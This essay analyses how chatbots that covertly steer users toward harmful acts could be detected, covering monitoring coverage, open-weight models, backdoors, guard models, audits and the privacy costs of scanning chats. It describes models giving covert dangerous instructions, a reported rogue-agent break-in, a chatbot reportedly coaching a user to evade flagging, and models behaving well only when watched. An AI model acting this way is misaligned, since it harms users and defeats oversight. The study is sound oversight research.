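Lawsuits can reveal much more detail, as the Gavalas and Tumbler Ridge suits already have. In the lock-up case, the technician's employer might sue after tracing its missing servers. Its lawyers could then ask the provider to search for other users the chatbot sent to the same address. The provider may have had no reason to run this search by output before, and it would probably object that the search exposed other people's chats.

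But someone has to know about the harm before they can sue, and the student and the electrician might never find out that they had done anything unusual.

A regulator with the power to demand documents doesn't have to wait for a victim to sue. In the Tumbler Ridge inquiry, British Columbia's privacy commissioner could examine the model's conduct as well as the user's. But that inquiry started from a known attacker, so even if the commissioner gets every document OpenAI is contesting, the findings may reveal little about users nobody suspects.

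### Reporting on one's own model

A company has good reasons to publicise a Russian influence operation. Doing so makes its investigators look competent and gives other companies details they can use, and the blame falls on someone else. But if the company reported that its own chatbot had directed people to commit crimes, anyone suing it could use the report as evidence. The company also holds the full records and decides whether a strange set of replies was steering or an ordinary mistake.

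The Hugging Face case shows how one provider handled this conflict. According to Avcioglu, the models were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. It acted quickly and said plainly that its models were responsible. But Hugging Face had already warned the public of a breach the week before, as ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports, and people were speculating about an outside AI agent. OpenAI's openness is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if nobody else had noticed the break-in.

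Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to share complete records so that independent researchers could investigate, according to *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its own safety committee. On 26 August it published a technical report that gave outsiders far more information than they usually get, but OpenAI still chose what to include. People steered by a chatbot would have less influence than Delangue, who runs a well-known company with its own security staff and logs.

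OpenAI initially treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and only later understood it as misalignment. A provider could make a similar mistake with the lock-up by recording three cases of invented facts without asking why they all involved the same address.

### Missing error rates

Published totals show that providers find a good deal of abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. Neither figure shows how many cases the company missed. Anthropic's 832 accounts could be 83% of a total of 1,000 or about 8% of a total of 10,000.

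No provider seems to publish recall or a false positive rate for detecting steering in live conversations. Recall is hard to measure for such rare cases, and a company may not want to tell attackers which abuses it tends to miss. It could reduce the second problem by giving the figures to an auditor in confidence and publishing only a range.

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the audits will cover monitoring for steering. The companies will also be hiring their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial audits.

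An auditor could roughly estimate recall by planting test cases. Suppose the auditor writes 200 conversations in which a model steers a user, runs them through the provider's live monitoring without telling the staff who handle the flags, and finds that the system flags 30. Its recall on these conversations is 15%, and with 95% confidence the true figure for conversations of that kind lies between about 11% and 21%. The auditor could also plant sets of linked errands like the three in Tanner's Yard, to see whether anyone at the company connects them. The result would still depend on what the auditor thought to test, since a model with a real aim might choose errands that no auditor had thought of.

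## What goes unseen when a model runs outside its developer's service?

An auditor can plant test conversations only where someone is monitoring, and much use of AI models happens where their developers can't see it. The clerk with the warehouse alarm, for instance, used an office assistant built on a model, and that assistant could have reached her in at least five ways. The message telling her to switch off the alarm at nine on Thursday might be the same in each case, but different people could read it.

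### Five ways to deliver the same message

If the clerk uses the developer's own app, the developer has the whole chat, her account and any earlier chats, and it can step in. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes how the company's misalignment monitor for its Astra models can pause a ChatGPT conversation. The user can usually read an explanation and decide whether to continue. A pause like this would suit the clerk's case, but the monitor mainly checks a model's own actions, and her assistant only gives advice.

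When another company builds an app on the model, that company sees the chat, and the developer usually sees the messages without knowing whose they are. OpenAI keeps logs of these messages for 30 days, so by the end of a seven-week conversation like Jonathan Gavalas's, its logs of the first weeks would be gone unless the app had kept resending the old messages. The deleted logs might include the evidence of whether the user or the model first suggested an idea.

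Coverage can also depend on how an app is programmed, which the clerk would never hear about. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor that pauses ChatGPT conversations also checks requests sent through one of the company's interfaces, the Responses API. It can stop those conversations only if the app preserves their context in certain ways. Otherwise, it can at most alert the app's operator. It doesn't cover a second interface, Chat Completions, though OpenAI's other safety checks still apply there.

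A developer's own app is sometimes no better protected than apps built on its API. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) sent the same multi-message attacks to both. ChatGPT produced the harmful content in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app, but the two ran different models, which may explain the gap. Gemini produced it in 62% of attempts through the API and 67% in the app. The simulated users were all seeking harm, so the audit shows how unevenly companies filter misuse but provides little evidence about models steering users toward harm.

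Under a zero-retention contract, the developer keeps none of the text. OpenAI makes customers with these contracts responsible for their users' compliance with its rules. Its existing checks for them assess each interaction separately, so they would never connect the caretaker's four days of advice. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The text stays in the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem, and the customer gets the full alert.

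Anthropic's policy was stricter at first. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that from June 2026 the company required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Regulated businesses found this difficult. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can now use some of these models without retention for internal work while the company introduces a replacement. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and under zero-retention contracts it keeps the classifiers' results but not the text.

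Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, in which the customer stores the records, Anthropic's software searches them, and flags go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. In principle this could protect the clerk better than monitoring by Anthropic alone, because her employer knows whether an alarm test is due on Thursday. But the warning signs Anthropic names are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and indications of stolen credentials, so her employer would probably get no flag. Each customer would also see only its own staff's conversations. If the student, the technician and the electrician sent to Tanner's Yard worked for three different firms, no firm would see more than one errand.

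An assistant built on an open-weight model can run without the developer's involvement. A host that runs the model and sells access to it becomes the provider and could read its users' conversations. A host that only rents out computers normally doesn't look at what its customers run on them.

Some requests reach a host through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models from over 60 companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenRouter learns what people use the models for. Software assigns a topic to about 0.25% of prompts and responses, reading at most the first 1,000 characters. This is enough to classify a chat as business or games, but it would not reveal that a chatbot had asked a clerk to switch off an alarm. OpenRouter designed this system for market research, and the hosts may run their own safety checks.

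On a private machine, the clerk may be the only person who ever sees the message.

| How the clerk reaches the model | Who could read the instruction | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The clerk and the developer | The whole chat and her account |
| Another company's app | The clerk, the app operator and the developer | Messages, usually for up to 30 days, often without her identity |
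| Zero-retention contract | The clerk and her employer | Results of automated checks, but no text |
| Open-weight model on a rented host | The clerk, whoever runs the assistant, and sometimes the host | Nothing |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | The clerk | Nothing |

### No log, no account, no recall

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up its ability to monitor the model and most of its ability to correct it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. After an update in April 2025, outsiders found that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic and was encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. It could publish a corrected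 version and stop distributing the old one, but people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

When a model steers users toward harmful acts, losing the ability to correct it for every user may be worse than losing the monitor. Suppose a fault leads a model to give dangerous instructions to 100 people a day, and the provider's monitor catches only five of these cases. If reviewers trace the five cases to the fault and the provider corrects it, all 100 people a day are protected, including the 95 the monitor would have missed. If the model is open-weight, someone might discover the same fault and the developer might publish a fix, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such a fix works only where people downstream adopt it. If they install it for 40% of the model's use, 60 people a day will still get the instructions.

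The developer also has no account to ban, though banning the clerk would have been pointless anyway. It matters more that the developer can't warn her. A provider that discovers its model has sent people to switch off alarms can email them. The developer of an open-weight model can only post a public notice and hope that the affected users read it.

It may also be unclear whose aim the model was serving. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, which gives any participant a chance to add a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A burglar with some technical skill could take a good open-weight model, train it to announce an alarm test whenever a user mentions a particular warehouse, and offer it as a free assistant for property managers. The clerk would then be carrying out a stranger's covert instruction,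 and the original developer would have no record of the change.

### Capable enough, and used for role-play

Open-weight models matter here partly because they are not much weaker than closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a wider gap of six to seven months in cyber skills, measured in October. It also gives an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the gap to be roughly twice as wide on tests with private questions, so public tests may overstate the ability of open-weight models.

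None of these tests measures the ability to influence people, but the known cases didn't involve today's best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Gavalas was using, scores about 147 on Epoch AI's index, while the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152. GPT-4o produced most of the conversations in the 19 people's chat logs. Its November 2024 version scores 129, well below the 141 of gpt-oss-120b, which is also open-weight. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could draw a user into a delusion, the higher-scoring models that people can now download may be able to as well.

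No one seems to have counted how many people use open-weight models for companionship or advice. The nearest evidence is from the platform OpenRouter, where Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled in the second half of 2025. Programming came second, at 15% to 20%. Closed models' share of all role-play on the platform fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. The researchers suggest that people choose open-weight models for role-play partly because content filters restrict these models less.

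These figures count tokens, and one person with a long-running story can use as many tokens as thousands of people with short questions. "Role-play" also covers games, adult content and creative dialogue, and few of those users are likely to be in Gavalas's position. But Google explains what Gemini wrote to him as role-play, so it is a little worrying that role-play was the most common use of the models that are hardest to monitor.

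Open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter has also grown, from about a third in late 2025 to 69% by June 2026. The later figure is the investor Tunguz's, and it covers only tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public, most of whom use the big companies' apps. But Aubakirova and colleagues warn that people often run small models themselves, and no central service can count that use, so the figures may understate it.

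### Guard models that anyone can run

Others can do some of what a provider does. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are guard models that anyone can download and run alongside another model. Feng and colleagues found that guard models often miss unfamiliar kinds of harm, but whoever runs gpt-oss-safeguard could at least give it a written policy on steering users toward harmful acts.

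Casper and colleagues object that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch such a filter off. This objection is nearly decisive against using the filter to prevent misuse, because a man who wants help with a burglary has no reason to leave it on. But the clerk doesn't want to help a burglar, so she has good reason to leave it on, and following a warning to check with the alarm company first would take her one phone call. A filter on her own computer could even work better than a provider's monitor, because it could warn her immediately, without a reviewer or a queue.

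A guard would work less well for someone like Gavalas. A user who believes a chatbot loves him may see the guard as one more enemy and turn it off, perhaps with the chatbot's encouragement. ChatGPT reportedly told the Tumbler Ridge shooter how to avoid being flagged again, and a model on a private machine could explain how to remove the guard.

Those who run the assistant for other people have mixed motives for adding a guard. The clerk's employer would lose money in a burglary and would probably pay for a guard if it knew of the risk. A companion app might lose subscribers if a guard kept interrupting users' romantic conversations. Steel and colleagues observe that a chatbot that refuses too much loses out to competitors, but there is no similar pressure toward safety, because harming someone rarely loses a customer and often nobody else finds out.

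### Hosts and app stores

A host that sells access to an open-weight model could run a guard on every reply and search for patterns across its customers. If all three people sent to Tanner's Yard used apps on the same host, the host could in principle spot the shared address. If the apps used three different hosts, which is quite possible when dozens of companies offer the same model, no host could spot the pattern. Hosts also compete on price and privacy, and a guard makes the service more expensive, while reading customers' chats makes it less private. Most hosts probably wouldn't do much more than look for illegal content without pressure from the law or from large customers.

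If researchers showed that a popular version of a model had been trained to steer people, a site that distributes it, such as Hugging Face, could remove it. Existing copies would survive, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. Removal would help against the burglar's free assistant, since most property managers would not go looking for a model that had been taken down.

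An app store can likewise refuse or remove an app, and it has a reputation to protect. But it deals with the app, not the conversations inside it, so it would usually learn of steering from complaints, and the clerk would have no complaint to make. A store could still require companion apps to run a guard and show that it works. That requirement would reach operators who have no reason of their own to install one.

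### Safeguards built into the model

Developers can try to build safety into the weights themselves, where a user can't simply switch it off. The usual worry is that a user could remove it by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after training. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that researchers have reversed other defences, called tamper-resistance techniques, by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

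Filtering would do little against steering, because steering depends on what a model tends to do with ordinary knowledge. The model that directed the clerk relied on the facts that warehouses have alarms and that alarms need testing. A developer could hardly remove such knowledge and still have a useful assistant. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests.

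Resistance to deliberate tampering also matters less when the user isn't an attacker. For steering, the more relevant danger is that someone weakens a safeguard by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. A property company might fine-tune a model on its maintenance manuals and end up with an assistant that gives more detailed answers about fire alarms but is less likely to mention the danger of switching them off. Both the company and the developer would want to prevent this, so a safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would be valuable even if a determined attacker could still remove it.

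### Testing before release

A developer can't take back an open-weight model, so it has to do most of its checking before release. The Singapore Consensus recommends testing how much harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. A test for steering would need different conditions: weeks of simulated conversation, a lonely or suspicious user, a companion persona, and versions of the model fine-tuned for ordinary business uses. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need a wider margin of safety than closed ones, so a result a provider might tolerate in its own app could be a reason not to release the weights.

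Casper and colleagues also discuss *staged deployment*, in which a developer offers limited access before publishing the weights. The developer could then monitor real conversations while it could still decide not to publish. Suppose it checks 10 million conversations and finds no covert instructions. If its monitor were perfect, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 10 million. If the monitor caught only 5% of cases, the same result would be consistent with a rate 20 times higher, or 6 in a million. A model with a hidden aim might also behave well while it was being watched, so finding nothing would be weaker evidence against a hidden aim than against a bad habit.

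A developer that cares about its reputation has some reason to run such a trial. But it also has rivals, and Tunguz notes that use of open-weight models jumps with each new launch. A trial of several months would take up most of the average four-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

### What outsiders gain from open weights

Open weights also make it much easier for outsiders to test why a model gave a harmful instruction. Anyone who has the transcript and the right version of the model can rerun the conversation, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model. They can also record the model's internal activity, as the researchers who mapped the Assistant Axis did with three open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek R1 as a case where open weights enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

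The provider of a closed model has both the model and the conversations. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its conversations are hard to collect because they are scattered across private machines and small hosts. If users donated their logs, researchers could check whether the model repeated the behaviour seen in them and examine its internals when it did. Outsiders couldn't inspect the model that produced most of the 19 people's logs.

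No current inspection method can show that a model has no hidden aim. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders who have only the weights, and not the training data or code, can't reproduce how the developer made the model. Outsiders might therefore find a suspicious behaviour without being able to tell whether it came from bad data, a carelessly designed reward or deliberate tampering.

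Privacy is another benefit, and for some people the main one. Someone who confides in a model on her own computer doesn't risk having a stranger read the conversation. A model without an internet connection also can't search for an empty lock-up or exchange messages with other copies of itself, which rules out some of the more elaborate kinds of steering.

Scale also matters. If covert instructions were equally common in both, a closed chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would give 100 times as many as an open-weight model with one million. A provider can also change its model for everybody at once, which can spread a fault or fix one. OpenAI delivered its GPT-4o update to a huge number of people, but it could also reverse the update quickly. Open-weight models are more varied. Aubakirova and colleagues report that by late 2025 no single one handled more than a quarter of the open-weight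 tokens on OpenRouter. This variety offers less protection if many of the models are modified versions of the same few originals, because, as Tse and colleagues warn, they may share the same flaws.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right, though one of the framework's two sponsors, Z.AI, releases open-weight models. The lack of evidence is also hard to interpret, because Tse and colleagues say that developers can't observe how people use their models after release. A developer would therefore lack evidence whether or not its open-weight model was steering people on private machines.

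## What does monitoring cost users in privacy?

Software that could check conversations on a provider's service for a model steering users toward harmful acts also processes what people write about their illnesses, debts and marriages. People who run a model on their own computers can confide in it without a stranger reading what they write, but they get no help from a provider's monitor.

Suppose a hospital nurse has had two epileptic seizures at home and hasn't told her manager. She asks a chatbot how to stay awake through a week of night shifts. It tells her to skip her evening epilepsy tablets, because they make her drowsy, and not to mention the seizures at work. If she follows this advice, she could have a seizure while looking after patients. A good monitor would flag the reply, but anyone who reviewed it would learn about her seizures, and she could lose her job if her employer found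 out.

### How long providers keep a chat

Software scans the nurse's chat in any case, but a person will probably never read it. Much of the risk to her comes from what the provider keeps afterwards.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves ordinary chats until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, but it can keep them longer for security or legal reasons and gives no upper limit.

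Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives a retention period of 30 days after a user deletes a chat on Claude's consumer plans. But if Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years.

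Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, though users can shorten this to three months. Google (2025) warned that it keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because it stores them separately from the user's account. Terms.Law (2026), which publishes automated assessments of companies' terms, found the same rule in force in June 2026.

| Service | Saved chats | Shortest option | Flagged or reviewed chats |
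|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days after deletion, or for temporary chats | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons, with no stated limit |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days after deletion | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | 72 hours with saving turned off | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them |

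Under terms like Claude's, a false alarm lets the provider keep a harmless chat for two years instead of 30 days, even if nobody reads it. Suppose a user has 100 harmless conversations a year and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. The provider can also keep the software's scores for five years longer than the text, and without the text it may be unable to check whether a high score was a mistake.

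Business contracts have stricter terms, but with exceptions. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, with written notice, to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. These contracts protect the customer, who may not be the person typing. Anthropic designed its new safeguards to send flags to the customer's staff because many regulated companies wanted to review flags themselves. If the nurse had used an assistant provided by her hospital, a flag could go to colleagues of the manager she is hiding her seizures from, and she might well prefer that a stranger at Anthropic review it.

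### What reaches the police

Governments ask OpenAI for user data far more often than they used to. *Content requests* are for what people wrote or uploaded and what the model produced, typically under a search warrant. *Non-content requests* are for details such as names, email addresses and payment records. *Emergency requests* concern a danger of death or serious injury. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

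| Requests received by OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the non-content requests, 62 of the content requests and one of the emergency requests. OpenAI reports American national security requests separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the same period. Anthropic received far fewer ordinary requests in those six months: 20 for non-content data, two for content and none for emergencies.

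These tables leave out what a company reports voluntarily. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In the first half of the year, it received an average of 73 government requests for content a quarter, so it now seems to volunteer information about users' conversations more often than governments ask for it. OpenAI didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but not a breakdown of referrals by country.

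Referrals seem to have risen steeply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the earlier figure at roughly 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI has loosened its criteria since then, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean its users have become more dangerous.

Child safety reports are much more common. OpenAI sent 126,597 to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Several reports may be about the same user. OpenAI says a report may contain the illegal content and information about the user and the victim.

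If police receive only the user's half of a conversation, they may be unable to tell whether the model steered the user. In the case of the Florida man who wrote about killing his ex-girlfriend, the sheriff's office got two months of his messages without ChatGPT's replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting. Federal agents had passed on the file, so it isn't clear who left out the replies. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, a lawyer likewise argues that OpenAI handed over only his client's messages. If an investigator received the nurse's messages in this form, she would lose her privacy, and the file would lack the evidence that the chatbot had told her to skip her tablets.

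### Would people stop confiding?

Critics of monitoring worry most about people who have nobody else to tell. A teenager with violent thoughts might say nothing if he expects a police visit. According to Mint, OpenAI has said that reporting users too readily could do unintended harm, for instance by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* mentions an Australian study that found children may feel more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. If monitoring scared those children off, some might never tell anyone.

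The little evidence on how users behave is mixed. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reports that almost all the chatbot users questioned shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about their father's death. Most did nothing to protect their privacy, but a few avoided voice mode because they thought they might get absorbed and reveal too much.

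Ordinary worries about privacy don't seem to stop most people from confiding in chatbots. But the evidence for this is a small qualitative study of people who still used chatbots, so it would miss anyone who had stopped, and it was about empathy rather than fear of being reported to the police. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how monitoring itself affects what people tell a chatbot.

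A provider could look for a chilling effect by comparing the share of conversations about a sensitive topic, such as suicidal thoughts, in the weeks before and after a widely reported arrest, like that of the Florida woman who used Claude as a "diary". It could then check whether the share of conversations about cooking changed in the same way. If only the sensitive conversations became less common, that would suggest a chilling effect, though some of those users might just have moved to another chatbot.

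Withholding information can also make the chatbot's advice more dangerous. If the nurse doesn't mention her epilepsy because she fears that someone will read it, the chatbot can't warn her that missing sleep may bring on a seizure, and the monitor can't detect that advice about staying up all night is risky for her.

The chilling effect probably depends more on what a provider does with a flag than on the scanning. A provider could promise never to report a user because of a flag raised by the model's advice, unless someone's life is in danger. If the nurse believed that promise, she would have much less to fear from the monitoring.

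### Who gets flagged by mistake?

A false positive rate of 1% is an average, and monitors flag some people's harmless conversations far more often than others'. The clearest evidence involves language: when Feng and colleagues added detectors of unfamiliar text to their guard model, it flagged nearly 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili. A provider that used those detectors and kept flagged conversations for two years would store almost everything its users wrote in Swahili.

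Other groups are at risk of being wrongly flagged because of what they write about. A woman describing her husband's violence uses many of the same words as someone planning an attack, and so do crime novelists and people with intrusive thoughts. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, nearly four in ten of the software's labels for violent thoughts were wrong. No provider seems to have published false positive rates for different groups of users in live traffic.

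The Swahili errors were largely fixed, but similar errors may be harder to fix for people who have survived abuse or have a mental illness. A provider can see which language a person writes in, but it usually doesn't know who belongs to these groups. To measure their error rates directly, it would have to collect some of the most sensitive facts about its users. It could instead pay volunteers from each group to write realistic test conversations, and publish how many of those its monitor flags. This would be less accurate than measuring live traffic, but nobody would have to label real users.

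### Courts, litigants and thieves

Once a conversation is on a company's computers, people may try to get it for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI made the company keep chats that users had deleted, though most of those users had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI has since said that this duty ended on 26 September 2025.

Private litigants can also ask for a particular user's data. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify the user before disclosing anything in a civil case, where legally possible and appropriate. But what a user tells a chatbot generally lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer. If the nurse's hospital ended up in court over a patient's injury, lawyers might well want to know what she had asked about her shifts.

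Thieves would be especially interested in flagged chats, because a high proportion contain confessions, threats or sexual material, already sorted by subject. A random sample of conversations would be mostly recipes and homework. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping less data and restricting access to it. For business use of its most capable models, Anthropic records every time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, in a log that reviewers can't alter. This should deter employees from reading chats out of curiosity, but it would do little to protect the chats from a valid court order.

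Deleting everything quickly isn't always in the user's interest, though. If police accused the caretaker of preparing to burn down his building, the stored chat would be his best defence, because it would show that the chatbot had suggested each step.

A provider could keep proof that a transcript is genuine without keeping the transcript. It would store only a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single word. The user would keep the text, and a court could later recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one. The provider would add a long random number to each chat before computing the hash and leave that number with the user, so that no one could guess a short message and test the guess against the hash. This would protect the nurse and still help the caretaker, but only if he had saved his copy. Police can sometimes get a chat without the provider.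 According to The AZB, investigators in Missouri searched a student's phone with his permission and found his apparent confession to damaging 17 cars.

### Built for one danger, used for another

Building a monitoring system costs much more than extending it. Once software scans every chat for threats of violence, someone will propose that it also look for drug use, tax evasion or, in some countries, criticism of the government. Companies can also find new uses for the records. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, interprets Anthropic's privacy policy as allowing the company to train models on a conversation flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training.

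Anthropic's practice is understandable because classifiers need examples of harm and real ones are scarce. But a user whose chat the software flagged by mistake would lose a choice that other users still have.

Monitoring for steering would be an extension of this kind. Providers built most of their systems to catch users who want to do harm, and searching for faults in the model would give them a reason to analyse many more ordinary conversations, including the nurse's. This could still be worthwhile, but it needs a limit on how the provider may use what it finds. For example, a provider could keep the steering monitor's results in a separate database that its account-enforcement staff can't search. Because the provider can change such a rule whenever it likes, an outside auditor or a regulator would have to check that it still applied.

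### Is it gentler to watch the model?

Monitoring for faults in the model doesn't require treating the user as a suspect. It rarely requires identifying the user, and it would usually lead to a correction to the model and perhaps a warning to the user.

Monitoring a model for harmful steering requires nearly the same text as monitoring its users, because a chatbot's replies repeat much of what users tell it. Watching the model instead of the user therefore changes the consequences for the user much more than it changes what the monitor reads. Providers can reduce this exposure in several ways, but each makes some steering harder to catch.

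A provider could give the monitor the chatbot's replies but not the user's messages. This would hide very little in the nurse's case, because the reply names her tablets and her seizures and makes clear that her workplace doesn't know. It would hide more for someone who pasted in a friend's private letter and received a two-line summary.

Without the user's messages, the monitor would also lose context it needs to judge the reply. The nurse might have written that her neurologist told her to skip a dose before a brain scan. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, adding the customer's message made classifiers only slightly more accurate, but the dataset consisted of businesses pushing their own goals, which is usually visible in the reply. The user's messages would probably matter more when an investigator has to decide whether the user or the model first proposed an act.

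A better version would have software rewrite each reply as a general instruction, such as "told a user to skip a prescribed medicine and hide an illness from an employer". Reviewers could spot a dangerous pattern in the model's replies from thousands of these lines without learning that any of them was about a particular nurse. But the software would still read the original, and rewriting would remove important details, such as the address in Tanner's Yard that three strangers received.

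**A provider could publish only group-level findings.** Clio already does roughly this when its privacy filters are on, since analysts see descriptions of groups, not individual chats. The nurse's secret would reach a person only if many others had received similar advice, and then only as a general pattern. Software would still read and summarise her conversation, and the provider would still hold the original.

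The main loss is that small groups disappear. If analysts see a group only when it includes at least 50 people, the three errands to Tanner's Yard will never appear. Now suppose a fault leads the model to tell one user in a million to skip their epilepsy tablets. If the provider has 100 million conversations a day, each from a different user, and analyses a random million of them, it will find about one case a day and take about 50 days to reach the threshold. If it analyses all of them, it will find about 100 cases on the first day. Using a threshold to hide individuals therefore gives the provider a reason to scan everyone's conversations.

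Group counts can also leak a little. If a count for one hospital drops from 51 to 50 on the day the nurse closes her account, a colleague could guess that she was in the group. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each published count:

published count = true count + noise

In a common version, the provider chooses a number ε and adds noise that averages about 1/ε in size, assuming each person can change the count by at most one. With ε = 0.1, a count is off by about 10 on average. Adding or removing the nurse then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so an observer learns almost nothing about her. Noise of this size hides a group of three but not a group of 1,000.

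A provider that kept only group counts also couldn't warn affected users individually. It would know that its model had given dangerous advice to 1,000 users, but not which ones. It could show everyone a general notice, or keep a sealed list of affected accounts that software could use to send warnings without showing staff the names.

**Checking on the user's own device.** Software on the nurse's phone could read both sides of the chat and warn her that skipping epilepsy tablets can cause seizures, without reporting anything to the provider or her employer. The check would expose her words only to someone who could see the phone, though this could be serious for a user whose partner reads their notifications. The provider would still receive the chat because it runs the model, but it would no longer need to keep a copy for this check.

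Unlike any central monitor, the device can ask the user a simple question, such as "Has your doctor told you to stop these tablets?" The answer settles what is unclear from the transcript. A false alarm also takes only a few seconds of the nurse's time and involves no reviewer or record.

False alarms would still be a nuisance. At a 1% false positive rate, a user with ten conversations a day would get a false alarm about every ten days. If covert instructions occurred in one conversation in a million, the same user would get a real warning about once in 274 years, and most people would learn to ignore the warnings long before that. The check would be more useful for more common harms, such as a chatbot that keeps confirming a false belief.

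A check that reports to nobody also can't connect one user's chat with another's or alert the provider to a fault in its model. Users could choose to send in a flagged exchange, which would help a good deal, but the clerk who thought she was testing an alarm might see no reason to. The check would also protect privacy only as long as it kept reporting to nobody. A government could order the company to make it report users to the police, and an ordinary update could do this without their noticing.

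### When the provider can't read the chat

Messaging apps such as Signal use *end-to-end encryption*, which lets only the sender's and receiver's devices decrypt a message, so the company carrying it can't read it. This doesn't work in the same way for a chatbot, because the model is the receiver and ordinarily has to process readable text on the provider's computers.

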